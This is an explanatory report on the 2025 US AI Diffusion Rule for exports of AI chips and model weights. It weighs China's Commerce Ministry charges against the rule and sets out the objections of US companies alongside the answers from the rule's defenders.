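# China's Commerce Ministry and the US AI Diffusion Rule

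## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the most powerful AI models. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, under the title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Companies would have needed US permission to send such chips almost anywhere. Eighteen allies would have been nearly exempt, most other countries would have faced a cap on chip imports, and China would have remained shut out. Within hours, China's Ministry of Commerce denounced the rule as an abuse of export controls and promised "necessary measures". Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips concerned, also objected. The US government never enforced the rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the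 rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

### Export licences and the earlier controls on China

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need one for most commercial technology. BIS also publishes in advance how it will treat applications. A "presumption of approval" means it will usually grant the licence, and a "presumption of denial" means it will usually refuse. Some shipments qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying if it meets set conditions.

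BIS applied these tools to China's AI industry in October 2022, when it began to require a licence for sending China advanced AI chips and certain machines for making them. According to the text of the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the concern was that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI to make faster decisions, design weapons and watch the population. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the controls to more countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam. To close a workaround, it also began to require a licence for chips delivered anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. In December 2024 BIS added limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip, and on more chipmaking equipment.

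So by January 2025 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips, at home or through a foreign subsidiary, without a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse. The Diffusion Rule left this alone. In the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, it made "no changes to the strict rules" for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. (Those rules have loosened since. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved Chinese applications for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review.)

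The earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of a few countries. The Diffusion Rule would have added limits on how many chips other countries, such as India and Brazil, could accumulate. The theory was that a large enough cluster anywhere could be used to train a frontier AI model, and that the model or the chips might then end up in China.

### A licence requirement for the whole world

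The rule began with a worldwide licence requirement for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they packed enough performance into a small area. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's power. It is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length corrects for that. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16), more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

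Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a rule covering only goods exported from the United States would have missed them. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The version for advanced chips had applied only to shipments bound for certain groups of countries, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS replaced that list with the word "worldwide". A server built in Malaysia around Taiwanese-made chips, for a customer in Brazil, would have come under US licensing even if it never passed through the United States. China calls this kind of reach "long-arm jurisdiction".

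BIS made two exceptions where requiring a licence would have done harm for little gain. Private companies outside the embargoed countries could receive chips without a licence to develop, manufacture or warehouse them, which kept supply chains running. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, could also be exported to most of the world without a licence.

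### Allies, capped countries and embargoed countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which most commentators call tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve of these were European (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Chip sales there were nearly unrestricted. The White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says "no restrictions" applied, but a buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. A buyer located in an allied country also did not qualify if its parent company was from outside the group,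 so a data-centre company in Germany with an Indian parent counted as Indian.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe. License applications for these destinations, or for companies based in them, faced a presumption of denial.

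All other countries fell in the middle tier. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* both put their number at about 120, though subtracting the other two tiers from the membership of the United Nations leaves closer to 150. The middle tier included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and the Gulf states, as well as Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union.

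BIS would presume approval for exports to a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed there reached a national cap, and refuse after that. The cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. It limited the total stock rather than yearly imports, and chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted toward it. The cap was the same for every middle-tier country, from Iceland to India. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances, which the White House described as aligning its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States.

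### Small orders and approved operators

Buyers could get chips outside the national caps in two ways. The first was through small orders, which needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Each buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s, if the exporter shipped directly to the buyer and obtained a signed statement that the buyer was within its limit. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to qualify, especially those from universities and hospitals.

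The other route was for data-centre operators that wanted far more chips. An operator could apply to BIS for approval as a "validated end user", and its chips would then count against its own allowance instead of the country's.

Operators from the United States and the 18 allies could seek a universal approval covering data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. A company with this approval could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and these allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them.

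Operators from middle-tier countries could apply for national approvals, each covering one country. Their allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to just over 5 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each operator about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

| Allowance | TPP | In H100s, roughly |
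|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after a deal with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

(The White House gave its own figures in "advanced GPUs" without naming a model, but they all work out to about 15,800 TPP each, which is an H100.)

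As the table shows, a country could have ended up with far more chips than the headline cap of 50,000. A single approved operator could eventually have owned more than six times that number there, and several such operators could have worked in the same country. In return, they would have had to meet US government security standards, report their chip holdings twice a year and open their records to BIS. Applicants for national approval would also have had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not been moved, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

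Some of the conditions concerned China directly. An approved operator had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips from companies based in China or another embargoed country. It had to tell the US government about joint ventures with such companies and about all but the smallest Chinese shareholdings. Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government or military could have unescorted access to the data center. A cloud company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia therefore had to give up Huawei's chips to get large-scale access to Nvidia's. These conditions affected China's trade with third countries more than any other part of the rule, and far more than the tier system.

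### The control on model weights

The rule also covered AI models themselves, which US export controls had not done before. Training a model adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs are good. Someone who obtains the weights therefore has the model itself. The weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and a thief who copies them once can spread them widely.

BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. It applied a presumption of denial to buyers based outside the allied countries. The rule's technical notes count about six operations per weight for each piece of training data in a simple network. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.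 The control also applied to weights that a foreign laboratory, such as a French or Emirati one, produced on chips under US control.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. BIS knew of none at the time that had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks "for now". Closed models weaker than the best open one needed no licence either, since there would be no reason to steal them. The rule also added no restriction on using a model over the internet. A company in a capped country could have kept paying for access to the best American models, as long as the weights stayed somewhere that BIS considered safe.

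### The administration's reasons

BIS's first argument for the rule was about diversion. It cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. BIS argued that a licence requirement covering only risky destinations could not catch this, because the chips would go through a destination not on the list. A worldwide requirement would at least let BIS see where large orders were going.

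However, a Chinese developer that can rent chips does not need to smuggle them. The White House said the rule would stop China and other "countries of concern" from training advanced AI on exported chips, but would not restrict everyday uses such as telecommunications and banking. The rule therefore barred allied buyers and approved operators from renting out capacity to train frontier models for companies from outside the allied group unless BIS agreed.

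The administration also cared about where frontier AI gets built, as well as about smuggling and renting. In its fact sheet, it spoke of "keeping frontier training at home" and of making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS argued on security grounds that if the largest clusters and newest models spread in stages, governments have time to understand the dangers of each generation first. It also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which American technological leadership is itself a national security interest, a much broader justification than preventing diversion. A cap on Poland or Switzerland makes some sense as a precaution against leaks, but more sense as a way to keep the centre of the industry in the United States. This reasoning makes it hard to separate security measures from industrial policy.

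### The timetable

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. It took effect when it was announced on 13 January 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the most demanding security standards for data centres. The public could also comment until 15 May, and the official record shows 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

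The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began counting computing power against the national caps immediately. Its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had a table showing how much each country had used since 13 January. BIS last updated the table on 10 February.

The Biden administration wrote the rule, but the deadline for complying with it fell almost four months into Donald Trump's second term. Before Trump took office on 20 January, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* called the rule's survival uncertain. It said much would depend on whether incoming officials such as David Sacks, Trump's choice to oversee AI policy, saw the rule as a weapon against China or as a burden on American companies.

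## What did China's Commerce Ministry and state media say, and do the charges hold?

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which handles both trade policy and China's own export controls, responded to the AI Diffusion Rule on the evening of its announcement, Beijing time. Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, appeared at 6:41 a.m. in Washington, or 7:41 p.m. in Beijing. By 10:45 p.m. Beijing time, CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, was quoting the ministry's response in *China vows 'necessary measures' after U.S. AI export controls* (2025). The ministry had only a few hours to study the document, which Nvidia put at more than 200 pages, but American companies had been protesting against a draft for over a week, and the ministry already had most of its wording ready.

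The response took the ministry's usual form, a spokesperson's answer to a question, as TMTPOST's *China Rebukes Biden Administration for New AI Export Controls* notes. The spokesperson made these points, in this order:

1. The measures tighten controls on AI chips and model parameters, extend long-arm jurisdiction, and obstruct third parties in their normal trade with China.
2. US technology companies and industry groups had complained that the measures were hasty, under-discussed and excessive, and had urged the administration to stop.
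3. The administration ignored them. This stretches the concept of national security, abuses export controls and blatantly violates multilateral trade rules.
4. The abuse hinders normal trade, disrupts market rules, affects innovation worldwide and severely damages companies everywhere, including American ones.
5. China will take "necessary measures" to protect its legitimate rights and interests.

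The English versions differ mostly in tone. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025) says the administration "turned a deaf ear" to industry and expanded its "long-arm jurisdiction". In the milder translation by the state news agency Xinhua, which appears in China Daily's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025), the administration disregarded appeals and extended "extraterritorial jurisdiction". The versions also differ in tense, which affects the meaning. Xinhua wrote that the action "has severely hindered" trade, while Global Times used the present tense. Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the translators had to choose. The rule was a few hours old and nobody had to comply with it until May, so the fourth point only makes sense as a prediction.

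### Standard phrases and new ones

Six weeks earlier, the ministry had responded to the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. China Daily's *Washington abusing restrictive measures* (2024) and Longport's *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions* (2024) both report that response, which can be compared with the ministry's response to the AI Diffusion Rule.

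| Subject | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National security | The US keeps expanding the concept | The US generalizes the concept |
| Export controls | Abuse | Abuse |
| Trade | Harm to market rules and the trade order | Harm to market rules and the trade order |
| Wider damage | Global supply chains | Global technological innovation |
| Companies harmed | Worldwide, American ones included | Worldwide, American ones included |
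| Kind of wrong | Economic coercion, unilateral bullying | Violation of multilateral trade rules |
| Complaints by US companies | None cited | Cited at length |
| Promised response | Necessary measures | Necessary measures |

The shared phrases reveal little about the Diffusion Rule, because the ministry used them even for measures it had not seen. When a reporter asked about rumoured US restrictions at a briefing on 28 November 2024, ministry spokesman He Yadong replied that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and "abusing export control measures", according to the MOFCOM (2024) transcript.

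The ministry had also complained about third parties before. The December package extended to chipmaking equipment made in Singapore and Malaysia, and the ministry objected then to US interference in China's trade with other countries. The January statement was new in mentioning model parameters (the ministry's term for the newly controlled model weights), appealing to multilateral trade rules and, above all, giving so much space to American companies.

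### Other countries' trade with China

The charge about third parties looks weak at first. The national caps did not limit a country's other trade with China, and a Brazilian company that stayed within the cap could have kept its Chinese customers and most of its Chinese suppliers.

However, the rule's reach over foreign-made goods complicates this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covered any sufficiently powerful chip from a plant whose major equipment derived from certain US technology, wherever the chip was sold. Chinese factories use American chipmaking machines, so on a literal reading Huawei would have needed a US licence to sell its best AI chips to Brazil. BIS could hardly have forced Huawei to apply, but a Brazilian buyer with business in the United States might have hesitated to buy the chips.

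The charge is strongest for data-centre operators that sought approval as validated end users. They had to give up advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, along with everything on a US Federal Communications Commission list of security risks, which includes equipment from Huawei and ZTE. They also could not have ties to Chinese military end users, and a joint research agreement counted as a tie.

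The most far-reaching condition required approved operators, along with their parent companies and subsidiaries, to follow US restrictions on investment in China even if they were not American. Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted Americans from investing in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. If a Gulf investment fund owned a data-centre company that wanted approval, the fund would have had to follow the same rules on stakes in Chinese AI start-ups as an American investor.

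The rule left some business with China open. An approved operator could still rent Chinese companies the computing power to run finished models, though not to train the most advanced ones. Operators also did not have to apply for approval, and one that preferred its Chinese partners could have stayed under the national cap or relied on small orders. But for a company that wanted to build at the scale of the American cloud providers, Washington was setting terms for its dealings with China, and the ministry described that fairly accurately.

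The complaint continued after the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025 along with new guidance on chips. China Daily's *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025) accused Washington of again trying to stop other countries from dealing with China.

### A rushed rule

The second charge came from American industry. CSIS's *Process Fouls and Consultations* recounts that six business groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and the National Association of Manufacturers, had written to President Biden about their concerns. John Neuffer, head of the semiconductor group, said the administration was rushing out the policy "without any meaningful input from industry". *US export control on AI tech draws criticism* (Fan, 2025) gave Chinese readers that quotation alongside the ministry's statement.

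The critics were right that the rule took effect before the public could comment. BIS described "extensive U.S. government consideration" of the dangers of advanced models, but this took place inside the government. The procedure was lawful because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS had also issued its October 2022 chip controls as an interim final rule.

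The charge is somewhat weaker because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave exporters 120 days before they had to comply. BIS said it allowed this time because the rule imposed "new global requirements" on a fast-moving industry, and companies should be able to study it and comment first. Goods already on their way to a port on 15 May could also travel under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June.

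TMTPOST reported that the rule would take effect only after a 120-day comment period, which would let the Trump administration weigh it. This was legally wrong but close to what happened in practice. The main exception was the national caps, since BIS started counting chips against them immediately. So the Biden administration did rush the rule out, but it gave companies time to comply. The lack of consultation with American companies was also an odd grievance for a foreign government to raise, and was useful mainly as evidence that the rule had critics in the United States.

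### National security and WTO law

BIS had a real security argument for at least part of the rule. It cited US intelligence assessments that advanced AI could support military operations and cyberattacks, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. The White House added that "countries of concern" were already using AI, including US-made AI, in these ways. If one accepts those assessments, preventing the Chinese military from getting chips through a third country is an ordinary security measure.

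The charge of overstretching is stronger against the caps on countries that pose no military threat, such as Switzerland, where the administration's economic aims mattered more. The ministry condemned the whole rule without making this distinction.

Its claim that the rule broke multilateral trade rules is a legal one, though the spokesperson cited no article. The relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow for trade in goods. Article XI forbids a member to restrict exports to other members except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it names quotas and export licences among the forbidden means. A cap of 790 million TPP is a quota, and the rule enforced it through licences. Article XIII adds that a member which restricts exports of a product to one country must restrict them similarly to all others.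 The rule capped India and exempted Japan. (Whether the GATT covers model weights sent over the internet at all is unsettled.)

The rule conflicts with the GATT on its face, so the case depends on the security exception. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances that include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long held that the words "it considers" leave the judgement entirely to the member invoking the exception.

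WTO panels, the bodies that hear disputes first, have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, and Russia won. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence twice, over steel and aluminium tariffs and over the labelling of goods from Hong Kong, because they found no sufficiently grave emergency. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases for three years because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges. The appeals therefore kept the rulings from becoming binding.

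On 12 December 2022, China filed a WTO complaint against the October 2022 US chip controls (DS615). A complaint begins with consultations, and if these don't settle it within 60 days, the complainant may ask for a panel. The United States agreed to consultations but maintained that the WTO cannot review or resolve questions of national security. By the time of the January 2025 statement, more than two years later, China had not asked for a panel.

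Before a panel, the United States could have argued that chips bound for China would indirectly supply the Chinese military, and the panel might well have agreed. The caps on Switzerland or India would have been much harder to defend, because the same argument would depend on chips being diverted onward from those countries. The capped countries therefore had a better case than China, for which the rule changed little. "Blatant violation" is too strong for a dispute that depends on an unsettled exception, but the legal argument is serious.

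The ministry kept making the WTO charge without testing it. Later in 2025, in remarks on an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, it again said that US controls "seriously violate WTO rules".

### Rich countries and poor ones

The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the Commerce Ministry's main charges and then accused the United States of splitting the world into tiers (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). He said the "real purpose" was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to scientific progress, and he spoke of worries about a "new tech Cold War". Guo was appealing to the governments in the middle tier, whereas the Commerce Ministry had talked about trade and companies.

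Part of this is accurate. All 18 allies in the top tier are high-income economies, and no developing country had unrestricted access. The flat cap of 50,000 H100s was also most restrictive for large, poor countries. It allowed about one chip for every 28,000 people in India, compared with one for every eight in Iceland.

But closeness to Washington explains the rule's tiers much better than wealth does, as Guo implied when he said that the rule favoured countries that are "close". Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are rich, yet all were in the middle tier. Many poor countries would have struggled to use 50,000 H100s by 2027, so the cap would not have bound them. There is no good evidence that the rule's purpose was to keep developing countries down.

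Guo contrasted the rule with China's own diplomacy, particularly a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity that the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus. Wang and Zhang (2025) reported in the Global Times article *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* that more than 140 countries had supported the resolution.

### Harm to companies everywhere

Nobody can check the Commerce Ministry's fourth charge against results, because the US government never enforced the rule. The forecast was plausible for chip sellers and for data-centre companies in capped countries, but "companies worldwide" was too sweeping. Buyers from the 18 allied countries would have noticed little change at home. Some American cloud companies might have gained, since they could win approval to build in many countries while local rivals needed a separate approval for each country.

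The best economic argument in the state media came from Ma Jihua, a telecom industry commentator. He told Global Times that exempting allies would not protect American chip companies, because they sell worldwide and would lose sales wherever the caps applied. He also called the policy a "small circle" of allies aimed at containing China. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, told Wang and Zhang that the rule would hurt Nvidia because the Chinese market is enormous. This argument is weaker because earlier controls had already stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China.

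Many commentators predicted that the rule would make China more self-reliant. In Fan's report, Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecom industry association, expected Chinese companies to invest more in research and achieve breakthroughs. *Ministry slams latest US trade restrictions* (Wang, 2025) reported the same view from officials and other experts. Hu Ming, deputy general manager of CCCC (Zhongwei) Big Data Technology, called the restrictions a "futile attempt" in Wang and Zhang's article, but acknowledged that they might slow Chinese AI for a while, as did Lü.

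Some of the evidence for self-reliance was poor. Ma said that Chinese telecom operators and some computing centres used domestic chips almost entirely. That may have been true of those centres, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had reported weeks earlier that it trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips. Wang and Zhang cited the chip company Phytium as proof of progress. They said it had sold over 10 million "graphics processing units", but then called the same products CPUs. Phytium is known for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers, which do not replace the chips that the rule restricted.

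The forecasts are also in tension. If the rule was futile, or would help Chinese chipmakers, it is hard to see why China needed "necessary measures" against it. The two views are consistent only if the rule would have hurt China's AI developers in the short run and helped its chipmakers later. Hu came close to saying this, but the official statements did not.

Other outlets were less concerned with economics. China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) treated the rule as part of a four-year period in which the US preferred competition and confrontation. The business magazine Caixin is less tied to the official line. Its long report, *China Was Ready for Biden's 11th-Hour Tech Export Rules* (2025), had a confident headline but began by explaining the licence requirement in neutral terms, without the ministry's adjectives.

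Chinese officials and journalists cited American companies as evidence that the rule would harm them. Global Times quoted Nvidia and Oracle, and Wang and Zhang added the Information Technology Industry Council. Yang Fan, spokesperson for the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), a state-backed business body, did much the same at a January briefing. Blooming's *U.S. Issues New Export Control Measures on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Yang cited American complaints that the rules lacked industry consultation and "legislative review", a phrase Nvidia had used in its own statement. The complaint about legislative review was weak, because Congress had already given BIS the power to write such rules. Yang also compared AI development to a marathon in which tampering with the track slows down every runner.

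These quotations were accurate, but the Americans objected for different reasons than Beijing did. Nvidia said the rule was only "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure", which conflicts with Beijing's view that the rule was meant to contain China. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, warned that it risked "handing most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors". Global Times printed his warning as a criticism of Washington, although Beijing would have welcomed the outcome he feared.

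## Why did US companies object, and what did the rule's defenders answer?

The American companies that Beijing quoted sell chips or rent out computing power, and the AI Diffusion Rule threatened both businesses in most of the world. Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, and 17 percent of its revenue came from China, as Dangor reports in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return* (2025). The rule hardly affected the Chinese share, because earlier controls already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the H20, a weaker chip it made for Chinese customers, fell below the rule's thresholds. Nvidia's new risk was in countries such as India and Malaysia, where its customers would have faced caps.

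Oracle, which rents out computing power, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Harithas (2025) judges in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the investment would probably have pushed Oracle past the rule's limit of 7 percent of a company's computing power in any one middle-tier country. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was also one of Oracle's top customers. Microsoft had data centres in many middle-tier countries, but the rule threatened it less because it was spending more than half of its $80 billion AI budget for the year in the United States.

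### Secrecy and haste

On 13 January, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, complained in a statement that officials had drafted the rule "in secret". Oracle's Ken Glueck had already attacked a draft on 5 January in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), writing that there had been no consultation and that companies would have only 60 days to comply. The final rule gave them 120 days.

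The National Foreign Trade Council joined other groups in a letter objecting that the administration had not asked industry or academia for data before publishing the rule. Wang reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association had warned a week earlier against making such a large change during a presidential transition. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, asked congressional leaders to overturn the rule if Trump did not.

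Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the think tank RAND, gave a partial answer on ChinaTalk. He said that in October 2023 BIS had asked companies for other ways to stop the diversion of chips to China, such as controls built into the chips, and got a lukewarm response. So BIS had consulted industry about the problem, but it had not asked for comments on national caps, the most controversial part of its solution.

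### Gaming computers and ordinary cloud services

Finkle also said the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, does exceed the performance threshold of 4,800 TPP, but the rule exempted gaming chips in most of the world. "Any gamer in Saudi Arabia, UAE, India is fine," said Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, on ChinaTalk.

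A source at Nvidia later made a better version of the argument to The National (2025), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, saying that hospitals and scientists use many of the same chips for work unrelated to frontier AI. Glueck similarly argued that most AI chips in commercial clouds run everyday features such as fraud detection. The rule's allowance for small orders would have covered most hospitals and universities, but not a large cloud company serving thousands of ordinary businesses.

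Heim acknowledged that this problem would grow. Chips keep improving and more of them can run AI, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more ordinary products. He thought BIS would have to keep revising the threshold.

### Would the rule have improved security?

Nvidia said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Glueck accepted controls on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. But he called fears of diversion "unfounded", arguing that cloud companies watch their chips closely and the largest data centres draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars".

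The defenders thought chips gave Washington unusual leverage. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) explains that the rule uses computing power to shape how AI spreads around the world. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in Biden's White House, argued in April 2025 that the United States and its allies had such an advantage in chips that "we should be careful where we send this" (Combs, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, 2025). Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rule, said at a public event attended by a reporter from The National that the chip controls aimed to stop China from building models that could help with targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare.

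Glueck's point about power use doesn't answer this, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't show who is renting the chips inside. Patel said on ChinaTalk that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for much of the new capacity in Malaysia. Goodrich described reports of a data centre that existed only to pass an inspection, after which its owners shipped the chips out. The rule's reporting requirements for approved operators addressed both problems. Glueck also wanted the government to know who controlled the largest clusters and who their customers were, so he mainly objected to the rule's breadth.

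The AI company Anthropic was the rule's most prominent corporate supporter. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, called the rule "essential" and proposed three changes:

1. Middle-tier countries with good data-centre security should be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington.
2. BIS should lower the allowance for small orders, since 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million and could attract smugglers.
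3. BIS should get more money for enforcement.

Oracle's Glueck had called the draft's allowance for small orders almost meaningless, whereas Anthropic saw a loophole. In its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic warned that smugglers could repeatedly buy just under the limit. The final rule counted each buyer's orders over a whole year, so smugglers would have needed several front companies or false statements, but Anthropic said Chinese firms were already setting up shell companies quickly.

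Some of Anthropic's smuggling evidence was weak. It cited an operation that sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company, which is about $226 per chip, when a data-centre AI chip cost around $30,000. It also mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy belly or packed chips with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Nolan reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (2025).

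Both incidents happened. TechSpot describes a woman who hid 202 Intel processors under a false belly, and two people whom Hong Kong customs officers caught with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. But the Intel processors were not AI chips, and Nvidia was right that people don't smuggle racks of AI servers under their coats. In its retort, Nvidia did not address a more relevant case in Singapore, where, according to Anthropic, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

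Nvidia's accusation about motives has some merit. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese laboratories, so it stood to gain from limits on their access to chips. Nvidia also had a financial interest, since it could lose sales under those limits. These interests are a reason to check both companies' evidence, but they don't show which company was right.

### Microsoft and the middle tier

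Microsoft wanted to keep much of the rule. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote a February 2025 post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, that praised the security standards for data centres and the conditions meant to keep adversaries from using them. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to enforce both. Glueck, by contrast, objected that the rule took its standards from US government computing and that thousands of commercial data centres abroad did not meet them.

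Smith wanted the caps removed and friendly countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland taken out of the middle tier. He wrote that customers in those countries could no longer be confident of buying enough computing power, so they would look for other suppliers. He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion there.

Heim replied that the rule could reduce the licensing burden on companies like Microsoft. Earlier controls had required a licence for every shipment to the UAE, while the new universal approval would let an American cloud company build in many countries. This answers the objection for the Gulf but not for Poland, where companies had not needed licences before.

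The defenders also thought the caps were generous. Goodrich pointed out on ChinaTalk that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's new supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons had 44,000 AI chips, fewer than each capped country could have imported. But the caps counted computing power, so newer chips would have used them up faster. Harithas calculates that an allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The total computing power would be the same, but a country limited to a fixed amount falls behind as everyone else's grows.

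That was partly intentional. Dangor reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep the frontier of AI in the United States and close allies while letting other countries benefit from the technology. Harithas warns that telling countries they may not try to reach the frontier causes resentment, even in countries that would never have reached it.

The rule's critics and defenders were closer on Poland and India than they sounded. Anthropic wanted a way for trustworthy middle-tier countries to get more chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better. The rule had no procedure for moving a country into the top tier, and adding one would have addressed much of Microsoft's complaint.

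### Lost sales

The companies' economic objection was that the rule would shrink their markets. Nvidia said it would "only weaken America's global competitiveness", and John Neuffer of the Semiconductor Industry Association said it would cede "strategic markets to our competitors". Glueck said it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent.

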